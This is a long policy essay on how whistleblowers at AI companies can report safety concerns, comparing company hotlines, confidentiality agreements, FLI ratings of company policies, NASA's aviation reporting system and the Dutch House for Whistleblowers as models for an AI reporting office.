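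Whoever controls the only channel can block it. The acting Director's office did this in 2019 with a legal opinion, and the Director's office did it in 2025, deliberately or not, by failing to answer. Both employees had followed the rules. An AI employee in the same position would have to stay silent or give up legal protection by going elsewhere, perhaps to a journalist. An exclusive channel could therefore cause the public disclosures it was meant to prevent.

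The value of another route depends on whether it is really separate. Suppose a report has to pass through two officials, and each has a 90% chance of passing it on. It arrives with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If the reporter can also use another route that is just as reliable and fully independent, the probability that at least one copy arrives is:

1 − 0.19² ≈ 96%

The 90% figure is invented. A second copy also increases the number of people who could leak the secret or the reporter's name. In the urgent-concern process, the employee's direct route depends on the same Director as the ordinary route, so it adds much less than calculated.

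An AI law could get much of the benefit without sending the dangerous material to two places. The evaluator could give her results to one secure office and tell a legislative committee only the date of her report and the company it concerned. The urgent-concern statute already allows something similar. In November 2025 the employee's lawyers sent the intelligence committees a copy of their letter to Gabbard about the missing instructions, so the committees knew about the problem more than two months before any member read the complaint. The committee would need a duty to keep even the evaluator's notice confidential, because her company would have only twelve possible sources to consider.

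She could also split the report, as the 2025 employee tried to do. One page could say that the company's summary understates the results of a biological test and that officials should ask for the raw scores, without needing to explain what the model had helped anyone to make. The office could then start work, or refer the page to another authority, while it arranged a safe way to receive the evidence.

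If the office did nothing within 21 days, the law could let the employee take the evidence to another named office with its own secure room. Both offices should publish their security procedures in advance, so that she doesn't need instructions from anyone before she goes.

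## How well do company channels protect the reporter?

The evaluator may well tell her own company before she calls any public office. Someone at the company could check the raw scores the same afternoon, and she would not have to worry about revealing trade secrets. But her manager and the officer who approved the summary work there too, and the company holds the access logs that could identify her. Many American companies have run anonymous channels since the early 2000s, when Congress began to require them for complaints about accounting.

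### Hotlines for accounting complaints

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It applies to companies listed on US stock exchanges. Each company's audit committee, a group of independent directors who oversee the accounts, must set up procedures for handling complaints about accounting and auditing, and a way for employees to submit such concerns confidentially and anonymously. Congress presumably chose independent directors because executives who received a complaint about false accounts might be the people who falsified them.

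The act does not specify who should receive reports. Many companies hire a contractor such as NAVEX or Safecall, which takes the call or runs the website, gives the caller a case number and sends the company a written report. The contractor usually does not investigate. A compliance officer or company lawyer reads the report and decides whom to question, and the audit committee may see only the most serious complaints and a summary of the rest. The contractor can keep the evaluator's phone number from her employer, but the compliance officer may still notice that only twelve people could have written her report.

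Most companies accept complaints on any subject through the same hotline, but the legal duty to provide one covers only complaints about accounting and auditing. A complaint about a misleading summary of a safety test would fall outside that duty unless the summary affected the accounts. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft all have this duty. Anthropic has had it since November 2026, when its shares began trading on Nasdaq, according to CoinGape's *Anthropic and OpenAI Employees Raise Safety Concerns Over Unreleased AI Models*. Its independent directors are therefore responsible for its channel for accounting complaints, while California's SB 53 lets a company put almost anyone in charge of the channel for catastrophic risks.

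### The search for a letter writer at Barclays

In June 2016 the British bank Barclays received anonymous letters about a senior banker it had recently hired. The letters raised concerns about his past conduct and about the role of the bank's chief executive, Jes Staley, in dealing with it. Staley thought the letters were an unfair attack on a colleague and asked the bank's security team to find out who had written one of them. Colleagues told him this was inappropriate, and the search stopped.

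The next month he asked again, mistakenly believing he was now allowed to. The security team got help from a US law-enforcement agency but never identified the author. The board learned of the search in early 2017, after another employee raised concerns about the bank's whistleblowing programme.

Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, fined Staley a total of £642,430 in May 2018. They thought he had a conflict of interest because the letter was partly about him, and that he should have stayed out of the matter. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000, but he kept his job. In December 2018 New York's Department of Financial Services fined the bank $15 million.

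The bank had a whistleblowing procedure and staff willing to tell the chief executive he was wrong, and together these stopped his first attempt to identify the author. When he tried again, the author stayed anonymous only because the search failed.

The British regulators could fine Staley personally because senior bankers in Britain have a legal duty to do their jobs with skill and care. Executives at AI companies have no similar regulator. If one of them ordered the same search today, the company might face bad publicity, and a lawsuit if the search led to retaliation, but the executive would probably not be fined personally.

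### Agreements that keep employees from regulators

A company can also discourage reports without knowing who might make them, by having everyone sign a confidentiality agreement. The SEC's Rule 21F-17, from 2011, forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency's staff about a possible securities law violation, including by threatening to enforce such an agreement.

The SEC first enforced the rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR. In internal investigations, KBR had witnesses sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no one the statement had silenced, but KBR still paid $130,000 and changed the wording so that employees could go to the authorities without asking first.

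A rule that staff must ask permission also destroys confidentiality, because an employee who asks the legal department whether she may speak to the SEC reveals that she wants to. The hedge fund D. E. Shaw created a similar problem for people who had already reported. It withheld certain deferred pay from departing employees unless they affirmed that they had filed no complaint with any government agency. Someone who had quietly gone to the SEC would have had to lie, give up the money or reveal her report. D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in 2023 over this and other restrictions.

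The rule also applies to private companies. In the same month as the D. E. Shaw case, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over its separation agreements. But the rule protects only communication with the SEC about securities law, so it would not help an employee whose contract stopped her from warning California about a dangerous but lawful AI release.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

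In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned, and the agreement forbade signers to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Within days of the press coverage, OpenAI said it would not take away anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the promise.

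Kokotajlo was one of the 13 people who signed the "Right to Warn" letter that June. They wanted companies to give up such agreements and to create a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation with relevant expertise. "Verifiably" implies that employees should be able to check that the channel hides their names, but with most company hotlines they have to take this on trust. The signatories seem to have worried about being named, because all four current OpenAI employees among them signed anonymously, as did two former ones.

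The next month, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements, in a letter that Senator Grassley's office gave to the press (Reuters, *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs*, 2024). According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, the agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before raising concerns with regulators. If so, they had much the same fault as KBR's statement. OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to prevent disclosures to regulators. The SEC does not appear to have announced any penalty.

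OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy that October and has since changed its contracts. It told the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, that its confidentiality clauses may still restrict what people say in public but allow reports to the company or a regulator. It also said it now uses non-disparagement clauses only when they bind both the company and the employee. These answers appear in FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety.

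### OpenAI's policy in detail

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) distinguishes misconduct from AI safety concerns. Misconduct includes breaking the law and intentionally violating the company's own safety policies. A safety concern is any good-faith worry that a model or product could cause harm. If the evaluator worked at OpenAI, she could probably describe the misleading summary as either.

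An OpenAI employee might do better to report a problem as misconduct than as a safety concern. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives her an update within 30 days. For some complaints, including those about retaliation, it may also check on her about a month after it closes the case. If she reports a safety concern instead, the compliance team and some technical experts consider whether the right people made the decision in question with enough information. OpenAI does not regard this review as a formal investigation. It promises to follow up and tell her when the review is over, but sets no deadline.

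She can report misconduct to her manager, to the human resources, compliance or legal departments, to the security investigators, or through the Integrity Line, which also takes safety concerns. The compliance team manages the line, which accepts anonymous reports by telephone or in writing and lets the company send questions back. All staff can use it, not only "covered employees", so using it does not narrow the pool of possible reporters.

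If a reporter gives her name, OpenAI promises to share it only with people who need to know it. Its promise to employees in the European Union is much more specific and closely follows the EU directive's rules on consent, identifying details and advance warning. That promise doesn't cover an evaluator in San Francisco, but OpenAI could extend it to her by moving one paragraph from the policy's appendix to its main text.

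OpenAI also states that it cannot obtain metadata (technical records of a visit or call) that would identify an anonymous user of the Integrity Line. If that is right, the company can't use her login times to narrow its search, as long as she doesn't read her messages on a work laptop. But it could still check who opened the results file. OpenAI forbids retaliation and promises to respect requests for anonymity. An employee could argue that searching for the reporter would break that promise, but the policy does not expressly forbid such a search, and the security team is one of the groups that may investigate a report.

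A company's promises to protect reporters may be hard to enforce. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) warns that an internal policy gives employees no legal rights unless it explicitly grants them, and that most American technology workers have contracts that let the company dismiss them at will.

### The other companies

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic was the only other company of the nine with a public whistleblowing policy. The policy covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. An evaluator there could use it if the misleading summary broke those rules. What happens to other complaints is less clear, and AIWI wanted to ask how the policy fits with Anthropic's other internal policies. People can report anonymously and still send and receive messages about their report.

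Google's code of conduct lists people staff can report concerns to and forbids retaliation, but Google DeepMind has not published a full policy. Meta's code refers to a "Whistleblower and Complaint Policy" that the public cannot see. Microsoft, which FLI did not grade, offers a hotline and a website where people can report without giving their names.

Meta is also preparing a procedure for AI risks that will accept anonymous reports. It told FLI that all these reports would eventually go to its internal governance team, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. Those executives may be able to fix a problem quickly, but an employee might want to complain about a decision one of them made. SB 53 does not require a company to show a report to an officer accused in it, so Meta could easily make an exception for reports that accuse one of these executives.

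xAI has a policy but has not published it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), its reason for this was that the policy "only applies to xAI employees". That would be true of most companies' internal policies, including several that anybody can read. xAI did not answer the 2026 survey, and SpaceX bought it that February, so its older answers may be out of date.

The table compares the six companies, with scores from FLI. "None found" means that FLI gave no points for that feature, either because the company lacks it or because FLI had no information.

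| Company | Public policy | Anonymous two-way messages | Separate route for complaints about executives | Published figures on reports and outcomes | Policy quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its scaling policy | Yes | None found | None found | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct only | None found | Yes | None found | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, according to its policy | Disputed | None found | 5.4 |
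| Meta | Code of conduct; AI procedure in preparation | None found | None found | None found | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | None found | None found | None found | 1.0 |
| Microsoft | Code of conduct | Accepts anonymous reports | Not rated | Yes, annual statistics | Not rated |

Publishing a company's reporting policy can help protect a reporter's identity, because employees can read it at home without asking anyone about it. One AI employee, interviewed for a campaign to make companies publish their policies, felt uncomfortable even asking how the procedure worked. In a team of twelve, someone who asked about the hotline in March would be an obvious suspect when a report arrived in April.

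Some companies are wary of outside interest in these policies. One sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter in response to its campaign to get the policies published, Transformer reports. AIWI was still trying to work with the company, so it did not name it.

### What the ratings measure

FLI gives each company 0 to 10 points on each of 29 criteria in five groups, and the overall score is the average of the five group averages. It scores the quality of a policy separately from its transparency, and it accepts what companies write in its survey. Google DeepMind therefore scores slightly higher than OpenAI, although outsiders can read OpenAI's policy but only Google's description of its own.

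At least one of FLI's scores seems to be wrong. FLI gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, but OpenAI's policy explicitly promises it. A score of 10 would raise the company's overall result from 5.4 to about 5.6. FLI also gave OpenAI 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI read the same policy and found no separate process for cases involving senior leaders. The policy mentions a check for conflicts of interest before the company assigns a report, and OpenAI told FLI that staff can report to a board member or committee. Both facts may explain the difference. If FLI swapped the two scores, the overall result would still be 5.4.

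Scores for the same feature have also changed a lot in a short time. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each a 10 for anonymous two-way reporting. Eight months later, only Anthropic got a 10. The other three probably did not all abolish their systems, so it seems more likely that the institute had different information or read it more strictly. A difference of 0.3 points between the leading companies therefore means very little. The gap between them and xAI is large enough to take seriously, though part of it may reflect xAI's silence.

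None of FLI's 29 criteria covers whether a company forbids its staff to search for an anonymous reporter. A company could therefore get full marks even if an executive tried to identify one, as Staley did at Barclays.

Companies scored lowest on checking whether their reporting systems work. None got any points for measuring the system's effectiveness, for a policy on how long it keeps reports, or for independent certification. FLI names Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens as examples of large companies that are more open and publish annual statistics. If an AI company received only two safety reports in a year, such statistics could expose a reporter, but the company could publish a range or combine several years.

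AIWI assessed OpenAI's policy in more detail and found it the most comprehensive of any leading AI company's. It judged that the 2026 version at least partly addressed eight of the 13 recommendations it had made on the previous version. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it received them. AIWI still found no appeals process, and no commitment to some things that SB 53 requires, such as monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may do these things anyway, but an employee deciding whether to report can only judge by the policy.

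### Whether employees trust the channels

A good policy does not help much if people are afraid to use it, so FLI looks at each company's record separately from its policy. Meta's policy scores fairly well, but an emergency arbitration ruling that Meta sought bars its former director Sarah Wynn-Williams from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. FLI argues that this kind of enforcement undermines the policy. FLI found no publicly reported retaliation at Anthropic, which is mildly reassuring, but it would not have found a case that both sides kept quiet.

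FLI finished collecting evidence in June 2026, before OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers who had worked with outside groups. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch (2026) points out in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's president had signed an agreement at the White House two days before the dismissals that committed companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Koch runs AIWI and is not a neutral observer.

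OpenAI denies that it dismissed three safety researchers for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it encourages critical debate about safety and would continue to be extremely forgiving of good-faith mistakes. The researchers wrote in an open letter that the way OpenAI communicated their dismissals had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

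The law probably would not have protected them even if they had been reporting a danger. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who says that California protects disclosures to the government or inside the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He doubts that the law should protect those disclosures. OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An employee who wants outside experts to check her concern therefore has to either get permission, which reveals the concern to her company, or ask the experts a question that contains no confidential information.

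It is hard to tell how the dismissals have affected people who might use the Integrity Line. FLI suggests that a company should publish an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but it lists no such survey for any of the nine companies. Most of the public evidence on what AI employees think of these channels is quotations from employees who were willing to talk to campaigners or journalists, and those employees may be unusually critical. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by having an independent firm survey its staff and publish the results, including how many replied.

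### The case for reporting inside the company

OpenAI argues that judging a safety concern takes a lot of context, and that people usually do it best in ordinary discussion with colleagues. This is often true. If the evaluator misunderstood how her team scored the test, a colleague could show her the mistake in ten minutes, while an official might need weeks to obtain the scores and find someone to interpret them.

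The company can also act faster if she is right. It can postpone Friday's release with one decision, while the attorney general might have to persuade a judge. The test results can also stay inside the company. When OpenAI announced the 2024 policy, it distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which is reasonable when the secret might help somebody make a weapon.

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others used the same argument to lobby against laws with whistleblower protections, saying these could expose trade secrets, though Anthropic later supported SB 53. The argument is much weaker against legislation, because SB 53 protects reports to the company itself and to public authorities but does not protect someone who sends a secret to a competitor or a newspaper. If anything, an employee with a safe way to reach an official has less reason to call a journalist.

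A company may also have a legal reason to take an internal report seriously. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a programme under which the US Justice Department will presume that it should not prosecute a company that reports its own wrongdoing within 120 days of an internal complaint and meets certain other conditions. This applies even if the whistleblower goes to the department first. The programme therefore gives companies a reason to act quickly on a credible report of a crime, but not on a report of a danger that breaks no law.

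### Who controls the channel

The main objection to internal channels is that the people who run them work for the company. AIWI quotes the National Whistleblower Center's warning that company lawyers who receive a complaint must act in the company's interest and have no duty to pass the complaint to the government. If the evaluator later sues, the lawyer who took her report may help defend the company, knowing her evidence and its weaknesses well.

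In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at Enron, sent the chairman an unsigned letter warning of an accounting scandal, and then met him under her own name. Enron did not dismiss her, but within days it was taking advice from an outside law firm on the legal risks of doing so. The firm's lawyer noted that Texas law did not protect corporate whistleblowers.

Lawyers can also make retaliation harder to prove. If they ran the investigation, the company might claim privilege over its messages about it and withhold what may be the evaluator's best evidence. AIWI notes that OpenAI does not rule this out.

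OpenAI has partly addressed the problem by having its compliance team coordinate reports. Compliance officers do not usually defend the company in court, so they have less of a conflict of interest than its lawyers. But they still depend on executives for their pay and promotion, and AIWI could not tell how independent the team is.

AIWI also cites research by Kohn and colleagues which found that internal reporters account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This sounds like a strong reason to go straight to the government, but it depends on how many people report internally in the first place. If 90% of all reporters do so, they face the same risk as everyone else. If only 75% do, their risk is three times as high:

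(0.90 / 0.75) / (0.10 / 0.25) = 3

It is uncertain what share of reporters raise their concerns at work first. The SEC has found that roughly three-quarters of the insiders it rewarded had done so, but they may not be typical. Reporting internally may well carry more risk than reporting only to an outside body, because an employer can more easily punish someone whose report it has read.

Someone who reports only inside the company may also have weaker legal protection. The Supreme Court held in Digital Realty v. Somers (2018) that the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation, which allows double back pay, covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Sarbanes-Oxley protects internal reports of securities fraud at listed companies, but its awards are smaller. An evaluator who thinks the summary misled investors might therefore want to report to the SEC before telling her company, or on the same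 day. OpenAI's policy lets staff go to an outside authority without notifying the company.

Companies could reduce the conflict of interest while keeping the speed and expertise of an internal channel. A contractor could send every safety report to a committee of independent directors, as listed companies can do with complaints about their accounts. The committee would have its own outside lawyer and could ask technical staff for help without showing them the whole report. The committee would be slower than a compliance team, so the policy should let the contractor call a director immediately if a release is only days away.

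The policy should also forbid anyone to search for a reporter without written approval from the committee, which might approve a search if a message threatened violence. Companies would have to explain this rule to their security staff in particular. At Barclays, the second search went ahead because the security team did what the chief executive asked.

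## Can one body receive every kind of disclosure?

If the evaluator decides to go outside her company, she has to choose among offices, few of which can do everything she might need. The SEC can punish a company for misleading investors, but preventing a dangerous release is not its job. California's attorney general can sue over a misleading summary but, as LawAI points out, has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law. The state's Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports but has no clear power to make a company change anything. A single office for every disclosure about AI would spare her the choice, but it would have to make promises to different people, and those promises might conflict.

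### What people want from a report

Staff at AI companies might contact such an office for at least six reasons. At the evaluator's company, they could look like this:

- Urgent warning: the evaluator thinks Friday's release is dangerous and wants somebody to delay it.
- Enforcement: she wants the state to punish the company for its misleading summary.
- Retaliation claim: her manager has moved her off biological testing, and she wants her old job back.
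- Learning from near misses: an engineer switched off a safeguard to fix a bug and almost released the model without it. He wants other companies to avoid the same mistake.
- National-security concern: a colleague suspects that a foreign government has copied the model.
- Confidential advice: the evaluator is unsure whether her team had a sound reason to discount some of the model's answers, and wants to talk to someone before she decides whether to report.

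| Purpose | Speed | Expertise | Powers | Access to the name | Onward sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent warning | Hours or days | Technical, to judge whether the danger is real | To obtain test results and delay a release | Helpful to the official who has questions; the company does not need it | Fast, to whoever can stop the danger |
| Enforcement | Months or years | Legal and investigative | To demand documents, question witnesses and sue | Investigators usually need it; the company gets it if she testifies | To prosecutors and other regulators, then perhaps a court |
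| Retaliation claim | Weeks, since she may be losing pay | Employment law | To restore her job or award money | Everyone involved needs it, including the employer | To the employer and the court |
| Learning from near misses | Weeks or months | Technical, across many companies | None over the reporter | Only until the office has asked its questions | Wide, without names |
| National-security concern | Days | Intelligence and computer security | To see classified records and investigate spying | A few cleared officials | Narrow, to people with clearances |
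| Confidential advice | Hours or days | Legal and technical | None | Optional | None unless she agrees |

An office can handle most of these differences through staffing. If it has separate teams, it can answer warnings within hours and also spend two years on a lawsuit. The harder problems arise when the office can help one person only by breaking its promise to another.

### Promises that conflict

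Suppose the engineer noticed his mistake too late, and the public used the model for two days without the safeguard. He will probably tell an office only if it promises not to punish him. But the release may have breached the company's published safety framework, which would violate SB 53. If the office also enforces SB 53, it will know from his report which records to request. Using the report against him would deter other engineers from reporting their mistakes. The office could instead ignore the violation, or look for other evidence and be ready to show that it did not rely on his report.

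Confidential advice conflicts with investigation for a similar reason. The evaluator may want to ask an adviser whether she committed a crime by e-mailing some of the test results to herself. She can't safely ask if the adviser has to tell an investigator what she said. If the office later helps prosecute the company and she testifies, the company's lawyers might also try to obtain the adviser's notes as earlier statements by a government witness.

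An office that collects reports of near misses should delete reporters' names as soon as it can, but someone who claims retaliation needs proof that she reported. Aviation has had a simple way to meet both needs for decades.

### NASA and the aviation regulator

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountaintop on its way to an airport near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots about the incident, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

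The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), explains that the FAA soon recognised its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA, the space agency, to collect the reports. NASA, which cannot fine pilots or take away their licences, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976.

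FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles a report:

1. A pilot, mechanic or anyone else fills in a form. One strip of the form contains the person's name and contact details.
2. NASA's staff check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it does, they send it to the authorities with the name still on it.
3. Otherwise they may contact the person with questions. They then stamp the strip with the time, return it and keep no copy.
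4. They delete anything else that could identify the reporter or the other people in the report.
5. If the problem is urgent, they send the report without names to the FAA and others who need to know.

The returned strip lets a pilot prove that he filed a report, even though NASA has deleted his name and so cannot leak it. FAA rules forbid the agency to use these reports, or information derived from them, to punish anyone, except in cases of crimes and accidents. If the FAA learns about a pilot's mistake from another source, it can still find that he broke a rule. But he avoids a fine or suspension if he proves that he reported to NASA within ten days and the violation was inadvertent, was his first in five years, and did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

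An AI office could likewise give the evaluator a signed and dated copy of her report and then delete her name from its records. If her manager punished her a year later, she could use the copy to show what she had reported and when. She would still have to prove that he knew or suspected she had made the report.

NASA's reporting system received about 400 reports a month at first. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million overall. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. The FAA, which sponsors the system, wrote in 2021 that nobody had breached its confidentiality under NASA's management. That assessment isn't independent, but pilots would probably not file thousands of reports a month if they thought NASA exposed the people who file them.

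NASA can warn the FAA about a danger but cannot make it act. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. ABC News found earlier reports in NASA's system from airline crews surprised by helicopters flying too close to them there. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, concluded in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* that the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters but did not analyse the data sufficiently or act in time. The FAA might have been just as slow if it had collected the reports itself. A law could reduce this risk by requiring the regulator to answer each serious alert in writing by a deadline.

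The system would suit the engineer better than the evaluator. He made an honest mistake, and other companies could learn from it without knowing his name. She is accusing her company of misleading the public, and officials can't correct that by sending advice to the whole industry. Removing identifying details also works better in aviation, where airline and air-taxi pilots filed 4,695 reports in February 2026. A report about an unnamed pilot at a busy airport could have come from many people. If NASA's staff removed from the evaluator's report everything that only twelve people knew, what remained might not be useful.

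### The Dutch House for Whistleblowers

The Dutch House for Whistleblowers (Huis voor Klokkenluiders) comes closer to being a single body. It advises employees who suspect wrongdoing, investigates wrongdoing and retaliation, and helps employers prevent problems. Parliament passed the law creating it in March 2016, and it opened that July.

*Advies voor een herstart van het Huis voor klokkenluiders* (Ruys, 2017), a review requested by the Huis's board, describes a very difficult start. Officials had four months to find offices, staff, a board and a budget, and they cut the budget from an estimated €5 million to €3 million. They merged three existing organisations, one of them partly because it came with its own funding, and some of the staff did not want to move. In 2016, twice as many people asked for advice as expected.

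By early November 2017 the Dutch House had received or inherited 965 requests for advice and received 28 requests for an investigation, but it had not completed any investigations. Ruys found that staff disagreed about the organisation's purpose, most visibly when deciding which requests to investigate. The whole board stepped down on January 8, 2018, according to a progress report by Huis voor Klokkenluiders (2018).

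Some of the trouble came from combining advice and investigation. Ruys described a group of advisers who wanted to support whistleblowers as much as they could, which some of their colleagues thought was excessive. But any new office would have struggled with so little time and twice the expected work, so this case does not show that the two functions can't be combined.

The law already put the House's advisers and investigators in separate departments. Many of the people whom evaluators consulted wanted two separate organisations, since an employer might doubt that a body which had advised the employee would investigate fairly. But the evaluation, *Bijlage bij evaluatie Wet Huis voor klokkenluiders* (van Mil and Reijerman, 2020), concluded that it was enough to keep anyone who had advised on a case from investigating it. It argued that the House's advisers explain the options and do not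 act as the employee's advocate, so the two jobs conflict less than they seem to. A single organisation can also apply the same definitions throughout, and an adviser who knows how the investigators decide can tell an employee whether a request is likely to succeed.

Their evidence is fairly thin. They interviewed staff at four unnamed public bodies that combine similar tasks, and staff at all four thought their arrangements worked. Public evaluations of three bodies did not identify the arrangement as a problem. None of this tests whether people tell an adviser less when investigators work in the same building. The bodies' precautions are still worth copying. One body made staff sign a statement at the start of each case that they had no earlier involvement in it, and several restricted who could open which files.

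The organisation is much busier now. Huis voor Klokkenluiders' *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), its annual report, gives these figures:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts of all kinds | 1,232 | 2,285 | 3,262 |
| New requests for advice | 369 | 467 | 697 |
| New requests for an investigation | 28 | 28 | 93 |
| Investigations finished | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The House investigates few cases partly by design, because eight other Dutch authorities can investigate wrongdoing in their own fields and the House does so only as a last resort. Its investigators assessed 43 requests in 2025 and rejected all of them, often because the person had no working relationship with the organisation or had a purely personal dispute with an employer. Advisers sometimes solved a problem without an investigation. For example, a school employee had complained that a chemistry classroom did not meet fire-safety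 rules, and the school did nothing until the House contacted it.

Waiting times are a bigger concern. The House aims to contact people within five days, but the wait had reached six weeks by the end of the summer and was down to three weeks by the end of the year. An evaluator who called on Monday about a release due that Friday would not have heard back in time. An AI office with the same range of tasks would need a separate team for urgent warnings and a rule against lending out its staff.

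People also often choose the wrong office. Of the 686 advice requests that the House closed in 2025, 28% came from people without the necessary working relationship, and another 15% concerned individual employment disputes that the law doesn't cover. The House received 58 requests to investigate wrongdoing and 29 to investigate retaliation, although it is the only one of the nine authorities that can investigate retaliation. It had expected more requests about retaliation than about wrongdoing, but people seem to go to the office with the most obvious name.

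Callers can stay anonymous, and 17% do, but they must give their names to get more than initial advice. The House does not contact the employer while deciding whether to investigate, because the employee could otherwise suffer even if no investigation follows. This practice would help the evaluator, who risks losing her job even if an official decides that her company did nothing wrong.

Asking the House for advice does not formally count as reporting, although some Dutch judges have treated the date of that first contact as the date of the report. An AI law should settle this in advance. If the evaluator asks an adviser on Monday whether to report and her company finds out on Tuesday, she should be protected even though she has not reported anything.

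Even the Dutch House for Whistleblowers can't take every kind of disclosure. The law exempts the intelligence services, so their employees have to report elsewhere. The House also can't yet fine employers for retaliation, because the government has put that power on hold.

### Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner

In 2023, Ireland added a Protected Disclosures Commissioner, a post held by the national Ombudsman, to its already long list of regulators and other officials who can receive reports from workers. The Commissioner mainly identifies which official should handle a report and forwards it, dealing with a report directly only if nobody else is suitable. A government minister who receives a worker's report must pass it to the Commissioner, which makes it harder for a politician to suppress an embarrassing report.

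A worker who does not know which regulator is responsible can therefore still report to the Commissioner, and one who does know can go straight to the regulator. The weakness is that the Commissioner depends on a second office to investigate, so a report may pass through both before anyone looks into it. How many referred reports the second office investigated, and how long each reporter waited to hear back, would measure the arrangement's success much better than the number of referrals.

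### Proposals for AI

In its advice on federal legislation, LawAI recommends either a hotline or a designated government office for disclosures about AI. The office would receive and process reports and "perhaps" respond to them, so LawAI leaves open whether it would investigate anything. Federal laws on railway and lorry safety offer a precedent, since they often direct an agency to write rules on how people can report security problems. LawAI mainly argues that people are more likely to come forward if there is an obvious place to go. It also thinks a formal process would reassure them that their information will reach the officials best able to use it.

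Beri and Baker want a more ambitious office that would serve the whole AI industry, investigate tips as well as receive them, and pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty. It would also advise people who are distressed or unsure whether they have enough reason to report. Combining intake with investigation makes sense because, as they point out, people stop sending tips to an office that does nothing with them. Doubt that anyone would act was one of the fears they found in at least 40% of their cases.

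But their study deliberately covers only how to attract tips, not how to process them, so it can't show that one office could do all of these jobs well. Paying rewards would also push the office towards enforcement. A tip about a fraudulent summary could lead to a large penalty, of which the evaluator might receive 10 to 30%. A tip about a dangerous but lawful release would lead to no penalty and so no reward, even if it prevented more harm. If the office measured its success by the penalties it collected, as financial regulators often do, its staff would have a reason to answer the fraud tip first.

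Some researchers have also proposed a clearinghouse for evidence of dangerous AI capabilities, such as the ability to help make a pathogen. A government coordinator would collect the evidence and send the serious reports to agencies that could prepare a defence. The idea comes from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw usually warns the people who can fix it before telling the public. Companies would be the main source of reports, though independent researchers and others could also contribute.

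A clearinghouse would be well suited to the evaluator's urgent warning, because it would not have to decide whether anyone lied or broke the law. It would be less suited to protecting her identity. Suppose the company tells the coordinator that its model gave little help with the biological test, and the evaluator sends the original results. If the coordinator asks the company why the two accounts differ, the company learns that somebody else has reported, unless the coordinator routinely asks every company for its raw scores. A clearinghouse also could not help her with a retaliation claim or punish the company for the summary, so she would need at least one other office.

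### One body that does everything

A single body would make the best use of scarce experts. An official who hears the evaluator's objection has to understand how companies score biological tests, and governments probably employ few people who do. If ten frontier developers produced a few dozen reports a year and five offices divided them, each office would get little practice. One body could hire a biologist, an employment lawyer and a security specialist and give them all enough to do.

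Many people who report a danger will soon also want help with their jobs, and if one body handled both, they would not have to explain everything again to a new official. In 88% of the whistleblower cases that the Dutch House closed in 2025, the employee had experienced some form of retaliation. The figure for all whistleblowers is probably lower, because people who are already in trouble are more likely to ask for advice.

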